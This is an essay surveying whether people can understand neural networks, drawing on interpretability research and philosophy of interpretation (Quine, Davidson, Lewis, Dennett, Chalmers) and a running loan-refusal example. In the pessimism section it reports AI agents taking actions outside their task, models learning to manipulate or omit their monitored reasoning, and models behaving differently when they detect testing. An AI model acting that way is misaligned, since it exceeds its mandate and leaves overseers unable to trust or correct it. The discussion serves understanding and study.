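# Whether users can understand AI systems that do not think as people do

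## What it means to understand an AI system

The AI systems behind today's chatbots, image classifiers and game-playing programs are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Programmers write a training procedure and run it on a large body of examples. The resulting system often works very well, but nobody laid out in advance how it should reach its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research that tries to recover the processes these systems use, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

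A loan applicant, a chess grandmaster or a mathematician may rely on an AI system's answer when neither they nor the system's makers can describe how it was produced. Whether such users can come to understand the system depends partly on the technology and partly on what they want to find out, because "understanding" can mean several things.

### How a network comes by its behaviour

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function that works roughly like a threshold. The output goes to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one point in this computation, such as the outputs of all the neurons in one layer. Activations change with every input, even though the weights stay fixed after training.

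Training sets a network's weights, and no step of it favours weights that a person could understand. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the standard case. Researchers collect examples together with the right answers, such as photographs of animals and the animals' names. A loss function measures how far the network's answer f(x) is from the right answer y; one common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))². Gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly to match. Researchers repeat this step many times, then test the network on examples it was not trained on. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, start the same way with text, where the right answer is whatever comes next in the passage. Developers usually then train them further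 to answer as an assistant.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) explains why a trained network is hard to understand even though every part of it can be inspected. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. Once the network is trained, its makers have every weight and can compute every activation, but they still cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

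Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand things through compact descriptions, and that a trained network may not have one. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found such rules for Go. Networks that sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, are hard to compress below about 100,000 numbers, and a person could not read even the compressed version. Lillicrap and Kording attribute this to the many facts about the world that no formula yields. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns carry them, and one in a famous song is red. A system that knows such facts has to store them.

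In 2019, the two authors allowed that someone might yet find a useful in-between language, and researchers have since made some progress. Reading a network one neuron at a time mostly failed, because a single neuron often responds strongly to several things that seem unrelated to people. Newer tools have extracted millions of patterns, each spread across many neurons, from large models. Barez and colleagues consider these methods promising but incomplete. A traced pathway may be only one of several that produce the same behaviour, and most tracing methods account for a single word or word fragment of output, while users mostly care about whole answers. The 2019 conclusion is therefore now too pessimistic about parts of a network, though it is still roughly right about the network as a whole.

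Stein and Raidl argue that even designers who can inspect every step of training may be unable to explain why it went as it did, because small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, much as they do in weather and other complex systems.

### Opacity and where it comes from

Philosophers discuss this as opacity, usually starting from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given moment if that person does not then know all the parts of it that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

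The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so the same system can be opaque to a customer and less so to an engineer, or less opaque next year than it is now. It also sets a very high standard with the word "all", since hardly anyone knows every relevant element of anything complicated. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, which fits ordinary use better.

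Someone can also know every element of a process and still not understand it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce so much data that someone who wanted to know about turbulence or temperature would not know where to look. Engineers with a complete printout of a network's activations are in much the same position, because they have all the elements but lack the description they need. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is too narrow, and the glass of water suggests one reason to agree. For a user, then, a process is opaque if the user does not or cannot know the steps relevant to what they are trying to find out.

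The causes of opacity matter in practice because they call for different remedies. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2021) discusses three causes identified by the information scholar Jenna Burrell. The first is secrecy. A company or a state may keep its system secret, in which case a court or a law can force disclosure. The second is that most people lack the training to read code, even when the system is open to inspection, and education or a hired expert will help with this. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over huge numbers of variables and the scale and style of human reasoning, which neither disclosure nor education addresses. A customer of a bank that uses a neural network usually faces all three obstacles, while the bank's engineers, who have doctorates and full access to the system, still face the mismatch.

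### Three kinds of difference from human thought

"Mismatch" is vague because a system can differ from people in several ways. It may respond to features of the input that people ignore or cannot perceive. It may reach the same result by a different procedure, as when a language model adds two numbers correctly without carrying digits the way schoolchildren do. Or it may use different concepts to classify things.

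A machine concept, as the term is used here, is a pattern in a network's activations that groups situations together and affects its output, whether or not people have a word for it. Barez and colleagues similarly define concepts as reusable units of information that need not have a natural human description, and they add that researchers have mostly studied the ones people can readily understand. Humphreys later moved in this direction. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) recounts how he and Ramón Alvarado asked whether some of a network's representations might be permanently unknowable because they have no counterpart in familiar language. A more hopeful case is AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and that grandmasters have tried to learn from.

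The best-studied difference between people and neural networks is in the features they use to recognize things. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that people see no change, but that a network then gets wrong. For example, a classifier labels a photograph "cat" when it still looks like a dog to everyone.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. Suppose a crude classifier multiplies each number by a weight of plus 1 or minus 1, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. An attacker then shifts each number by one hundredth of its range, raising those with a positive weight and lowering those with a negative one. No single colour changes enough to notice, but the total rises by about 31. Random noise of the same size would typically change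 the total by only about 0.5, because the shifts would mostly cancel. Real networks are far more complicated, but an attacker can still compute which direction of change has the most effect, and human eyes are not especially sensitive to changes in that direction.

The arithmetic leaves open why the weights point where they do. Many researchers used to treat adversarial examples as flaws, due to the large number of input values or to flukes in the training data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network has picked up on something real. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

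E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small alteration δ that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature can pass the first test but fail the second. Such a feature helps the network classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can exploit it. Training that rewards only accuracy does not distinguish these features from ones that pass both tests, so the network uses both kinds. Such training does not favor the shape of an ear over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

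In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", researchers took ordinary photographs, chose a target class for each (in one version at random), and altered each picture slightly until a standard classifier gave the target as its answer. They then labelled the picture with the target. To a person, the resulting labels look wrong, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well when tested on normal photographs with correct labels. Since the visible content of the training pictures pointed to the wrong answers, the network must have learned from the invisible alterations, and these must carry information that holds for real cats and real frogs. The result also explains why an alteration built to fool one network often fools another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns.

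This is strong evidence that some adversarial examples rest on real patterns, but not that all do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, citing a researcher who built adversarial examples that exploit no such patterns. The debate has since turned to other explanations, but Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still find no consensus on the basic mechanism. They suspect superposition, the packing of many features into fewer neurons, so that disturbing one feature also affects others. In small artificial networks, they found that changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In a real image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness changed superposition. The hypothesis is therefore credible but unproven for large networks, and even if it is right, the mislabelled-photograph result still stands.

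The features an image classifier uses are at least partly familiar to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a study in which people guessed what label a computer would give to adversarial images. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers evidence that some fragile features are entangled with meaningful ones and may be easier to interpret than they look. Still, a user who assumes that a classifier recognizes animals by their ears and tails, because people do, can be badly wrong about when it will fail.

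### What a user might want to know

Take a case with ordinary stakes. Maria applies to her bank for a loan of 20,000 euros, and a neural network refuses her.

A loan applicant may only want to predict what the system will decide, such as whether it would approve a loan of 15,000, or one of 20,000 if she first paid off her credit card. Anyone with access to the system can find out by submitting altered applications and noting the answers, without examining the network's internals, and for many users this is enough.

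Suppose the trials show that Maria would have got the loan with less debt. She now knows that debt made a difference, but not how, which is what someone asking for the cause of the answer wants to know. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes describing how outputs depend on inputs from explaining which intermediate variables are responsible. Inside the bank's network, debt may feed a pattern that tracks strained household budgets. It may also combine with her postcode in a pattern that in effect tracks her neighbourhood. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical outputs can compute them in radically different ways. If two such networks agreed on every application the bank had tried, they might first differ on an applicant unlike all the others.

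Whether the refusal was justified is yet another matter. The cause could be a missed payment in Maria's file, and the missed payment could be a clerical error; then the explanation is correct and the refusal is still wrong. The opposite also happens. If the bank has compared thousands of the network's past decisions with what borrowers went on to repay, it may have good grounds to trust the refusal although nobody can trace the computation. (Those grounds concern the risk of default. They leave open whether a bank may lawfully weigh a postcode.)

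A regulator cares less about Maria than about the system as a whole, including how it treats kinds of applicant it has not processed before, what it will do in a recession, and whether it contains a rule that no test has triggered. This is the most demanding aim, and trial applications are poorly suited to it. Tests can reveal that a system has some capacity but, as Barez and colleagues observe, they cannot establish that it lacks one.

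People who say that nobody understands AI usually mean that nobody has met the regulator's aim. Maria may need much less.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that mislead

Now suppose the bank writes to Maria that her debts are too high for her income. She understands the letter perfectly. She has understood an output, and that is different from understanding whatever produced it. The gap is easy to miss when the output is fluent prose, because until recently only people produced such prose, and readers are used to hearing a mind behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it linguistic pareidolia. (Whether the system itself understands the sentence is a separate question, with its own tests and arguments.)

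Two measures help in judging an explanation of an AI system's answer. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches the process that produced the answer. Simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the system will do on new inputs.

How well an explanation lets people predict a system's decisions (simulatability) is separate from how accurately it describes the way the system makes them (faithfulness). Suppose a letter refusing a loan implies that the network refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income. If that rule matches the network's decisions on 95 of the next 100 applications, its simulatability is high. But the network may have based those decisions on postcodes, in a city where indebted people live close together, and then the letter is unfaithful. A printout of every weight would leave out nothing about the process, but no one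 could use it to predict a single decision.

To test simulatability, researchers give some people the explanation, withhold it from others, and count how many of the system's answers each group predicts. Faithfulness is harder to test because the true process is unknown. The best available check is to change the factor that the explanation names, inside the network if possible, and see whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. How convincing an explanation sounds is not evidence of either property. Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their fragile features that when an explanation method forces its results to look sensible to people, for example by highlighting only the ears and the tail, it hides other features on which the classifier relied.

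### The case for pessimism, and a reply

AI's builders understand their own technology poorly, according to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026). He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", produced by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result, as neuroscientists do in brains, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He adds that the results of training become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

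The essay's title refers to another of Pachocki's claims, that no one should assume a machine will extend the principles it has been taught as a person would, because its intelligence comes from a different process. His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents behaved in a way that would be peculiar for a human employee. They followed a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but took other actions that were outside their task and went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings.

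Pachocki also reports that one of OpenAI's main ways of understanding its models is becoming less reliable. The company monitors written reasoning, the step-by-step text a model produces before its answer, and tries not to train on that text directly, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. He says this reasoning increasingly blends into messages and tool use that the company has to supervise, and that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

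All this comes from someone with access to the systems and little commercial reason to understate how well his company understands them, and he is probably right about the aim of understanding the whole. But that does not mean users must go without understanding. People have always dealt with other people and with animals, as a rider does with a horse, without knowing their inner workings, and they can understand a friend without a full description of the mechanism. Even our own minds are only partly open to us. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, notes that many of our brain processes are inaccessible to us, though we can follow what goes into them and what comes out.

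People usually predict what others will do by crediting them with beliefs and goals and asking what someone with those beliefs and goals would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, and Freire and colleagues collect arguments that the habit developed because it helped our ancestors anticipate one another. It requires no knowledge of neurons, and it works fairly well on chatbots.

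The reply is a good answer to the idea that users need to see inside a system before they can sensibly use it, but a weaker answer to Pachocki's point about generalisation. When one person predicts another, they rely mostly on what the two share, such as a body and a childhood, and with horses and dogs people have thousands of years of experience. A new AI model comes with a few months of testing, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes even that short record less reliable. Treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals may therefore predict its behaviour well in familiar situations and fail without warning in others, and users have no instinct for telling the two apart.

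## Interpreting a speaker with no shared language

To predict a system by attributing beliefs and goals to it, we have to decide which ones to attribute. This is usually easy with other people because we can ask them. In the 1960s and 1970s, several philosophers wanted to know how much of that ease depends on sharing a language, so they imagined a linguist who has to work out what a stranger means without a shared language. Their answers are relevant to neural networks because a network's activations are not in any language, even when its output is in English.

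### Quine's rabbit

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagines a linguist in the jungle who hears a local man say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She guesses that it means "Look, a rabbit" and tests the guess. Once she has worked out his words for yes and no, she points at other rabbits and asks "Gavagai?", and he says yes. When she points at an owl, he says no. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that answers like these are the only possible evidence of meaning, because meaning contains nothing beyond what speakers show in their observable behaviour.

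A second linguist could run the same trials and write down "Look, an undetached part of a rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear, so every yes or no that fits the first dictionary also fits the second. The first linguist could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she must first have translated "is the same as". Her rival can translate those words as "belongs to the same rabbit as", and the man's yes then fits both dictionaries again. Philosophers still disagree about whether the rival can always make his dictionary fit the answers. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor thought that better questions would rule it out, while Christopher Hookway thought that the rival could keep adjusting it, though his translations would become increasingly odd.

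Quine concluded that the linguist has nothing further to discover. He held that either the physical facts settle what a word refers to or there is no fact about it, and that the physical facts relevant to language are about behaviour. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence leaves rival theories open in every science, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about what the sciences study, such as trees. Quine replied that rival translations remain possible even after we have chosen one theory of nature and taken all its facts as given.

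That reply works only if behaviour is the only evidence available, and this assumption is the weakest point of the argument. A linguist who could look inside the man's head might find a reason to prefer one dictionary, and engineers can look inside a neural network. Quine never doubted that people can translate in practice. His linguist chooses "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, and Quine denied only that her choice is correct in some deeper sense.

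### Davidson and the principle of charity

Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, saw that what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose a man says "Es regnet" whenever it rains near him. The sentence may mean that it is raining or, if he is always wrong about the weather, that the sun is shining. Someone who knew either his beliefs or his meanings could work out the other, but at the start the linguist knows neither.

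Davidson's solution was to hold belief steady. Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own lights. The man can see the rain, so he presumably believes that it is raining, and the linguist can write a provisional rule:

"Es regnet" is true in his language if and only if it is raining.

She writes more rules like this, looks for words that recur across sentences, and revises any rule that later fails. She is trying to make sense of the man, which sometimes means supposing that he is mistaken. If he walks into a glass door, it makes more sense to suppose that he thought it was open than that he wanted to hurt himself.

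Charity still leaves some choices open, as Davidson showed with an example about Rome. Suppose "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true. The same works for any rule φ that pairs each thing with a different thing and never pairs two things with the same one. If we reinterpret every name of an object *a* as a name of φ(*a*), and every predicate F as true of φ(*x*) exactly when F was true of *x*, no sentence changes its truth value. So even complete agreement about which sentences are true cannot fix what the words refer to. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. He thought there are real facts about what people mean and more than one way to record them.

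The comparison with units suits Rome better than it suits another of Davidson's cases, in which someone keeps calling emeralds "blue". She may mean green by "blue" and be right, or she may mean blue and be wrong about emeralds. Davidson thought an interpreter could choose either reading and stick to it. Suppose the bank's network from the previous section marks as "high risk" a group of customers who nearly always repay. The output may track something other than the risk of default, or it may track that risk and be wrong about these customers. The bank cannot treat this as a choice of units, because it should relabel the output in the first case and retrain the network in the second.

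### Lewis and the facts about Karl

In 1974 David Lewis restated the problem for a man called Karl. Given all the facts about Karl as a physical system, the task is to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis allowed more evidence than Davidson, who had restricted his interpreter to the speaker's behaviour and the knowledge of which sentences the speaker holds true.

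Lewis also changed the order of interpretation, starting with beliefs and desires because much of what people do is not talk. Suppose Karl looks out of the window and fetches an umbrella. By the principle of charity, he believes what we would believe in his place, that it is raining. By a second principle, which Lewis called rationalisation, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so he presumably wants to stay dry. If he then says "Es regnet", a principle of truthfulness connects the sentence to the belief, because Karl asserts only what he thinks very probably true. Lewis also required that the meanings follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules, that Karl's beliefs normally show in how he speaks and acts, and that those beliefs be the same whether the interpreter describes them in English or in Italian.

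Lewis expected these six conditions to rule out seriously different solutions. They would still leave some minor questions open, such as whether "gavagai" means rabbits or brief stages in the lives of rabbits. But if two solutions met all the conditions and gave Karl radically different beliefs, he thought, a condition must have been overlooked. He later proposed another condition in response to Hilary Putnam's argument that almost any assignment of things to words can be made to fit. Under this condition, an interpreter should prefer more natural candidates for what a word refers to, such as rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts.

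A language model may not meet these conditions. A chatbot that only answers questions does almost nothing except talk, so an interpreter has no other behavior, such as taking an umbrella, to start from. Its truthfulness is also doubtful, because the first stage of training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, although later training usually rewards true answers as well. Preferring natural candidates can lead to the wrong interpretation, as it would with an image classifier that relies on textures no person can see.

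In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically. Karl is one of a kind of creature, and facts about others of his kind help to settle what is going on in him. It is unclear which others should help with a new AI model. They could be earlier models from the same company or the people who wrote its training text, and the two choices may give different answers.

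### Could there be a mind that nobody can interpret?

Davidson drew a much bolder conclusion from charity. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he argued that we can make no good sense of the idea that different people or cultures conceptualise the world in different ways. He thought a truly different way of thinking would come with a language nobody could translate into ours, and that we could never have grounds for saying we had met such a language.

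To have a reason for calling a creature's elaborate noises speech, we need to find that it makes some of them near rabbits, say, and others in the rain, and that this pattern makes sense if the creature is mostly right about rabbits and rain. Finding this is already the beginning of a translation, so if every attempt to translate fails completely, we lose our reason for thinking that the creature was speaking. Davidson also considered an indirect case, in which we can translate Saturnian and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot understand Plutonian ourselves. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating.

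Davidson's argument shows that we could not recognise a wholly uninterpretable mind. To show that no such mind could exist, he also needs the premise that there is nothing more to having beliefs than what an interpreter could in principle find. He accepted something close to this because he thought meaning was entirely public. Without the premise, I don't see how the argument can establish more than a limit on what people can recognise.

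Thomas Nagel argued against the premise in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. They could not understand the theory of relativity, and one of them who reasoned like Davidson might decide that there was nothing to understand. He would be wrong, and there could be beings who understand things we cannot, just as we understand things he cannot. Davidson can answer that the permanent nine-year-olds would still recognise physicists as speakers, since they could talk with them about rain and rabbits. That is a fair answer to the claim that interpretation could fail completely, but in giving it he would concede that an interpreter who understands some of a mind might never understand large parts of it.

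In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, Colin McGinn objects to charity itself, the requirement that an interpreter find most of a speaker's beliefs true. He argues that charity would keep the worry that we might be thoroughly wrong about the external world from ever arising, and that the worry plainly does arise. Davidson was happy to accept that charity rules it out. McGinn thinks the interpreter should work out what a speaker perceives before ascribing any beliefs.

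Part of Davidson's position still holds without the premise. In *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, Queloz describes a robot, adapted from an example by Andy Clark, that says "The cat is on the mat" whenever it faces a cat on a mat and never says anything else. Nobody would credit it with exactly one thought. To think that the cat is on the mat, a thinker must also be able to think that the mat is on the cat, or that the dog is on the mat. So any mind has a good deal of internal structure that an interpreter can look for. But nothing guarantees that this structure will resemble ours. Fazi holds that it may not, and borrows the term "incommensurability" from the philosophy of science for the relation between human and machine abstraction. Her leading example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Even there, people know what the stones are and that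 the program is playing to win, so an interpreter applying the principle of charity has a lot to start from. The failures of interpretation that arise with AI systems now in use are partial, and Davidson's argument gives little reassurance about those.

### The lion and the bat

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in the *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk, we could not understand him." *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) explains that words have their meaning within shared activities such as promising, warning and joking, and lions do not take part in ours, so the 'difficulty would remain even if the lion had a large vocabulary and good grammar. We might match the lion's sentences to what it does and still be projecting our own categories onto it. Just before the remark, Wittgenstein describes travellers who have mastered the language of a country with strange traditions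 and still cannot find their feet with its people. So he claimed less than people tend to think, and did not claim that the lion has no mind or that nobody could predict what it does. Elsewhere in the book he says that the behaviour people have in common allows us to interpret an unknown language, which is close to Davidson's view.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), Nagel argued that a complete account of how bats navigate by emitting shrieks and hearing the echoes would not tell us what it is like for the bat. Imagining oneself with webbed arms and poor eyesight reveals only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does. Nagel did not deny that zoologists can explain bats, or that we can ascribe hunger and fear to them. But he held that there may be facts beyond the reach of human concepts, and Davidson disagreed with him on this. Nagel's argument about experience does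 not affect a user who wants to know why a loan application failed, because she is not asking what it is like to be the network.

### When prediction works

Daniel Dennett held that a system really has the beliefs that best help us predict its behavior. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as we do with a pot on a stove. We can rely on what it was built for, as we do with an alarm clock, without knowing what is inside. Or we can take the intentional stance and expect it to act rationally on its beliefs and goals. Most people play against a chess computer this way, expecting it to protect its queen without calculating what its circuits will do.

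Dennett held that to be a believer is simply to behave in ways that the intentional stance predicts well. He thought the patterns in the behaviour are real, even though two interpreters may attribute different beliefs and desires and predict it equally well. In that case, he thought, no further fact determines which interpreter is right.

A remote-controlled toy car suggests why successful prediction may not show that a system has the beliefs we attribute to it. An onlooker predicts that the car will go round a puddle because it wants to stay dry and believes there is water ahead. The prediction succeeds, but the belief belongs to the child with the controller. Dennett could answer that the onlooker should consider the child too, and that the car alone stops being predictable once the child goes home. That answer is reasonable for the car but harder to apply to a language model writing the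 part of a pirate, where a reader predicts the next line best by asking what the pirate believes. The pirate's beliefs explain the text without being the model's. Looking inside the model helps us find what stays constant when it plays different characters, which we would want to know in order to tell what the model itself takes to be true.

### Chalmers's log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) turns Lewis's question about Karl into a research programme for AI. He replaces the physical facts about a person with the computational facts about a network (its structure, weights, activations, inputs and history), together with relevant facts about its surroundings. The task is to work out the network's propositional attitudes from these facts. A proposition is something true or false, such as that it is hot outside.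 An attitude is the relation someone has to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability of one half. Lewis admitted that nobody would ever have all the facts about Karl, but engineers come close to having all the facts about a neural network.

Much current research identifies only which concepts are active in a network. Chalmers argues that this is not enough, since the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". Whether the system believes something or has it as a goal matters as much as the content. A lending system that believes banks often refuse people from a certain group is describing the world, but it is discriminating if its goal is for them to be refused.

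Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running list of the system's attitudes. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement, held with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log is impossible because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore log only the active or most important attitudes and, ideally, the reasons that link them. He also allows for propositions that no human language can yet express, which would require new notation or words.

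He considers four existing methods, none of which produces such a log:

- **Causal tracing** finds where a network stores a fact. Researchers scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answers "Paris", then restore them piece by piece until it does. By altering the layer this points to, they can make the model place the tower in Rome, and even advise tourists to fly there. But if someone then types "Rome has a tower called", the altered model does not supply "the Eiffel Tower". The method also handles only one fact at a time.
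- **Probes** are small classifiers that read a chosen proposition off the activations, for instance that a key is in a chest. To train one, researchers must already know when the proposition is true, which is easy in a toy world and hard in the real one. A more flexible version first detects names and countries and then works out which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy".
- **Sparse autoencoders** rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a very long list. In a 2024 study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the longest list had 34 million items, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed to make sense, with Claude itself doing much of the judging. This method can turn up things nobody thought to look for, but it mostly finds concepts and not whole propositions.
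- **Written reasoning** is already in sentences, so it looks most like a log. It is often unfaithful, however, and leaves a great deal out.

The biggest gap is in understanding a network's attitudes. Examining its activations reveals something about what it represents as true but very little about its goals, which are what people worried about dangerous AI most want to know about. Newer tools that translate activations directly into English may help, if their translations are accurate.

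Some critics say that AI systems have no minds and so cannot have beliefs. Chalmers avoids this objection by speaking of generalised attitudes, in a sense in which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. This is a sensible way to get on with the research, but it may mislead readers. Human beliefs support many predictions because they come with much else, including memory and a dislike of contradiction. Readers who see the word "belief" in a log may expect all of that from a system that has little of it.

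### One pattern, several readings

Suppose researchers find a pattern in a language model's activations that appears whenever a text mentions rabbits. They face roughly the same problem as Quine's linguist, because several interpretations of the pattern fit the evidence.

| What the pattern might stand for | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The English word "rabbit" | It also appears for the French *lapin* and for photographs of rabbits |
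| Small furry pets in general | It is absent when the text is about hamsters |
| A plan to write "rabbit" soon | It appears even when the model's answer never mentions rabbits |
| Rabbits, the animals | It appears just as strongly for the Volkswagen Rabbit, a car |
| Undetached rabbit parts | Nothing |

These tests rely on what Chalmers calls information, meaning whatever in the world or the input correlates with the pattern. He pairs it with use, meaning the pattern's later effects. To test use, researchers amplify the pattern and read what the model writes. The best-known real case is an item that the sparse autoencoder found in Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But other bridges could also activate the item, which raises the same problem as Davidson's emeralds.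 Either the pattern means something a little broader than the Golden Gate Bridge, or it means exactly that and sometimes activates by mistake.

The use of a concept includes the inferences people draw from it, as well as the topics in which it comes up. Queloz imagines a lamp that lights up for every F and for nothing else. Its owner could identify every F without knowing what being an F implies. Similarly, the rabbit pattern would only detect rabbits if it had no effect on whether the model predicted burrows, fur and an appetite for grass. If amplifying the pattern changes all those predictions together, the label "rabbit" has much better support.

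After all this, the researchers still would not know the model's attitude, such as whether it believes there is a rabbit. The pattern would presumably appear when the model reads that there is a rabbit in the garden, when it writes a story about one, and when a user tells it never to mention rabbits. No experiment rules out that the pattern means rabbit parts rather than rabbits, but no user's prediction depends on the difference. The dangerous rival interpretations are those that predict the same behavior on every text the researchers have tried but different behavior on the next one.

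### Theories of meaning made for people

Amplifying a pattern shows what it does inside the system, but what an output is about may depend on things outside the system. Philosophers call this view externalism. Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that its lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. A person there could be just like someone here in every relevant inner respect, but her word "water" would refer to the other liquid.

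*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2024) uses the externalist tradition to explain how people and AI systems could share concepts. It argues that philosophers must first generalise externalist theories, because these were made with people in mind. In Saul Kripke's account of names, for example, parents name a baby, and other people pick up the name, each intending to use it for the same person as before. This intention ties later uses of the name to earlier ones. As far as anyone knows, a bank's network has no such intention when it processes the name "Maria". One could conclude that its output is not about Maria, or ask whether the bank's records connect the uses of her name in another way.

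Cappelen and Dever treat charity similarly and connect it to what the interpreter can come to know. They discuss a signal that might be about a snake or only about a coloured region. If charity means interpreting the signal so that it is true as often as possible, the coloured-region reading is better, because the signal is then true even when the thing on the path is a garden hose. But the snake reading gives the interpreter knowledge worth having.

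The approach has practical consequences for the bank. Two networks might both print "high risk", one trained on records of missed payments and the other on loan officers' past decisions. On an externalist view, the second output may be about what loan officers would have done, and someone who studied only the weights could miss this. One weakness of the theory is that it assumes AI outputs have content instead of arguing for it. According to a *Philosophical Quarterly* review, the essential premise of *Making AI Intelligible* is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the matching human sentences. Whether a model's words mean anything is itself disputed. There is also a danger that people will loosen a theory of human language until it supports whatever conclusion they wanted about machines.

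### Do people and models share enough?

Fenoglio thinks all these projects look for meaning in the wrong place. He argues that people and language models do communicate, but that only the people hold anyone accountable. The human reader alone decides whether an answer is correct, only people answer for the consequences of acting on it, and an output has no standing until someone takes it up. On this view, asserting something means making a commitment that others can challenge, and a model makes no such commitment when it writes a false sentence. Mutual understanding would require both sides to take part in the same practice of giving and asking for reasons.

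Fenoglio applies this to the incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, which Pachocki took as a sign of how strangely a machine may extend its principles. In Fenoglio's view, the models pursued an objective people had set, by a route nobody had foreseen, and people remained responsible throughout. He says greater ability would not change this, because taking part in a practice is a position, not a skill. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

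The best reply I have found in the literature accepts much of that description and questions what follows from it.

*Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (Wallis, 2026) argues that models do language without understanding it. Like Wittgenstein, Wallis takes meaning to lie in use, and he proposes that models have picked up from human writing the practices that give our words their point. If so, a language model is almost the reverse of Wittgenstein's lion, which has a life of its own but none of our words. The model has no such life, but it has absorbed an enormous record of ours.

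*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) offers a different reply, based on experiments in which artificial agents start with no words or conventions and develop regular signals because a shared task rewards coordination. The signals have public standards of correctness, since a wrong one makes the task fail. Fenoglio responds to such cases by saying that conventions among machines count as norms only once people assess them. This keeps his position consistent, but nothing a machine does could then count against it.

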